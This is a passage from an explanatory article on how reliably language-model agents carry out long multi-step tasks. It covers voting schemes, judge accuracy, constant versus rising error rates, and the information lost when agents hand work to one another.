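The success rate fell from 76% on the 143-move puzzle to 16% on the 168-move puzzle because a few positions in the longer puzzle were very hard for the model. If every move had the same error rate after voting, the success rate would have fallen only to 72%. The model's error rate was close to zero on most moves, but at some of the hard positions it chose the wrong move more than half the time. In those positions, more votes make the wrong move more likely to win.

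The puzzle's length did not reliably predict its difficulty. With voting, GPT-5.2, a stronger model, solved the puzzle in every run with 14 pieces per side, in no runs with 15 and in 96% of runs with 16. Different models also had trouble with largely different positions, so a mixed group might do better on this puzzle, although Pushkin and Abbé did not test one.

Their own remedy, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context on difficult moves. The model first answers the same question several times. If all the answers agree, the system accepts that answer. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The system then chooses the current move by a vote among these sequences. A sequence that starts from the earlier position counts only if it reproduces the move already made. Looking ahead can expose a wrong move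 that leads to a contradiction a few moves later.

For o4-mini, looking ahead made some easy moves slightly less accurate and the hardest ones more accurate. This suits a long task, where the least accurate step limits the accuracy of the whole task. LEAD still can't correct a move the model always gets wrong, since unanimous answers never trigger the lookahead. At 13 pieces per side, the first round takes 13 answers. If the model gives the same wrong move 60% of the time, all 13 answers will almost never agree on it, but if it does so 99% of the time, they will all agree in 88% of runs.

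### Voting on less exact work

The same pattern appears when a model judges other work. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-120B decided whether programming work met given criteria. It judged each criterion nine times. On 80.2% of the criteria it was usually right, and voting brought its accuracy there close to 100%. On the other 19.8% it was usually wrong:

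| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the criteria it usually got wrong | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

The last figure follows from how the table was made, because the same nine judgements determined which criteria counted as usually wrong. The single-vote accuracy of 10.5% is more informative because it shows that the model was wrong nearly every time on most of these criteria, so further calls had little chance of correcting it.

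Some models hardly vary from run to run. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to predict how individual voters would vote. Over five runs, Claude gave the same prediction every time for more than 99% of voters, and Llama for 84% to 90%. For the group of voters that the models represented worst, five runs gave no measurable improvement over one.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers makes its errors rarer but more alike. With reasoning, voting became less effective on the problems where it could still change the result, but there were also 2.7 times fewer of these problems. The model's overall accuracy can therefore improve even as voting contributes less. Voting across different models doesn't always help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a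 majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the most ambitious claim for voting in business. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.4 errors per million actions on tasks such as checking invoices and sorting customer complaints. Its authors work for Lyzr, which develops such systems. They used models that were wrong 5% of the time and took five votes per action, or up to 13 if the first votes disagreed. Programs grouped answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" would count as the same vote.

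Showing an error rate of 3.4 per million with 95% confidence takes about 880,000 actions without a single error. The claim also conflicts with the paper's own formula for shared errors. It assumes that with probability ρ all models succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they fail independently. The error after the vote is then

ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*P*_ind,

where *p* is the error rate of one model and *P*_ind the error of a vote among independent models. Patel and colleagues report a ρ of about 0.08 between models of different families. With *p* = 5%, the first term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. They conclude that the system tolerates a correlation of up to 0.99, but this comes from a mistake in rearranging the formula. The correct limit is below 0.007%. The 3.4 errors per million are therefore best read as what voting would achieve if errors were almost perfectly independent.

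### Keeping track of a long calculation

In MAKER, votes protect the position as well as the move. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, studied a system in which one model carries the state of the calculation without any vote. The model has to compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The calculation has 64 rounds, and the model has to carry four 32-bit numbers from one round to the next. It makes 196 calls to small tools, each depending on earlier results, and one wrong bit makes the fingerprint wrong.

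With exact tools, gpt-oss-120b produced the right fingerprint in 21 of 34 completed runs on one provider's servers, which corresponds to a constant error rate of about 0.25% per call. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, some because the researchers stopped them during development. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and raises the equivalent error rate to 0.8% per call. Pai and Xian, who work at a start-up, describe the counts as provisional.

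They then replaced the exact tools with calls to the same model, taking the majority answer from three calls for each operation. Voting corrected most arithmetic errors. When a run still failed, the cause was nearly always that the main model had passed on a wrong number or skipped part of the procedure. Correcting every tool's result didn't fix those runs. The theory predicts this when redundancy covers one part of a system but not another, as when perfect copies feed an unreliable voter.

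The main model's failures were far from random. Nearly half of the 71 runs without a result stopped within the first 24 calls. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which no successful run did. When the model was not shown its own earlier reasoning, it usually began to loop or stopped early, within 12 to 24 calls, even when the same words appeared elsewhere in its input.

### Whether errors come at a constant rate

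A constant error rate per step would let engineers predict long runs from short tests. With MAKER's fresh calls, the rate hardly changed with the number of disks, although a few positions were much harder than the rest. The evidence for a constant rate is weaker when a single agent works on a task from beginning to end.

Ord's original reading of METR's data implies that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. In late 2025, METR estimated these horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes. The ratio is 0.09, so the success rate falls much more gradually with task length than it would at a constant failure rate. In the curve Hamilton fitted, this ratio corresponds to *k* = 0.48, further from 1 than his estimate of about 0.6 for AI agents.

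The longer horizon is uncertain because METR had few tasks of that length. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the true value were at the bottom of that range and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.25, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Differences between tasks could produce a ratio of 0.09 even if the failure rate is constant within each task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of ten hours on 70% of tasks at each length and 21 minutes on the other 30%. It would then complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches METR's measurements.

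*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of several lengths, with 23,392 attempts in total. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B did almost equally well on short tasks, completing 74.7% and 75.8%. If each model had a constant failure rate per unit of length, they should also have done about equally well on very long tasks, but Llama completed 54.5% of those, 20 percentage points more than Qwen. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on short tasks, with 94.9%, but fourth on very long ones, with 66.7%. Results on short tasks therefore don't reliably predict how models will rank on long ones, whatever caused the order to change.

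### Models that see their own mistakes

One mechanism could make the failure rate rise during a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so failures reflect how well a model carries out simple instructions over many turns.

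Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length by editing the conversation record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measuring its accuracy on a later turn. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Accuracy also fell over many turns when the record was entirely correct, so length alone also reduces accuracy. Using a larger model did not remove self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering were largely free of it.

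Self-conditioning affects the number of errors more than the chance of a flawless run. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps before its first mistake and on 10% afterward. It still completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But the expected number of errors rises from 1 to 4.3. This matters most in work where someone can repair a few mistakes at the end.

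A history without mistakes can also help. Pushkin and Abbé found that once GPT-5.2 had made a correct first move in a sequence of eight, it stayed accurate for the rest. LEAD uses this effect by keeping only sequences that agree with the moves already made. MAKER gives each call no history beyond the previous move, which avoids the harm from past mistakes but also loses the benefit of past correct moves. That loss may explain why isolated calls failed on some hard positions that a model could solve when it reached them from an easier one.

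### What is lost when work changes hands

Someone has to decide what information to pass to each fresh call. Outside such puzzles, one agent usually writes instructions for another and receives a summary in return. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) tries to measure how much information is lost in these exchanges. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its figures need more caution than their decimal places suggest.

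He pictures a tree of agents in which those at the bottom find facts and every agent above summarises what it receives. If an agent receives *b* items, each survives into its summary with probability

*C* · *b*^(−δ).

Here *C* is the chance that an item survives when it has no competition, and δ describes how quickly crowding reduces that chance. From 600 records of AI agents doing research in everyday use, He estimates δ at 0.34. An agent that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many.

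Dividing the work among more agents doesn't reduce the crowding loss in this model. With 100 facts and one agent, crowding leaves 100^(−0.34), or 21%, of the facts. With ten agents who each summarise ten facts for one agent above them, crowding leaves 10^(−0.34), or 46%, at each of two levels, which is again 21% overall. The extra level also adds the fixed loss *C* and the risk that an agent misunderstands its instructions.

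The estimate of *C* comes from 550 searches that returned exactly one result. The agent's next message mentioned that result in 57.1% of cases. For the instructions, He used 1,012 runs of multi-agent systems in which other researchers had marked coordination failures, and estimated that an agent interprets its instructions correctly 93.9% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives 53.6%. By this estimate, a system with two levels keeps about half of what a single agent would keep, and one with three levels keeps 29%.

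The weakest part of this calculation is the 57.1%, which measures what an agent mentions after its own search, not what it reports to another agent. A search result may also be useless, so ignoring it may lose nothing. The estimate for instructions is more firmly connected to handovers, but the evidence that failures increase with the number of instructions comes mainly from one of the five systems studied. He also treats a misunderstood task as a total loss, though an agent that misunderstands part of its task may still return something useful.

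Levels partly make up for their drawback by keeping some errors out of the top agent's record. An error that enters that record stays there, while an error that a lower agent makes may disappear when that agent finishes. With 100 facts, a single agent reads all of them, but the top agent in a two-level tree reads only ten summaries. Balancing the two effects, He finds that two or three levels are best. In 743,819 recorded actions of working systems, however, agents did not delegate more as their records filled up. They usually delegated at the start of a session or not at all.

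An agent can also lose information when it hands work over to itself. In *Beyond pass@1*, giving agents a memory of earlier episodes never improved their reliability on long tasks, and it made six of the ten models worse. Dividing tasks into smaller ones worked much better. The difference may depend on whether the smaller task comes with everything needed to do it.

The handover itself could use redundancy. If two agents summarised the same material and each kept a given fact 57% of the time, at least one summary would contain it 82% of the time. With three agents, the figure would be 92%. These figures assume that the omissions are independent, but agents that consider the same fact unimportant will all leave it out.
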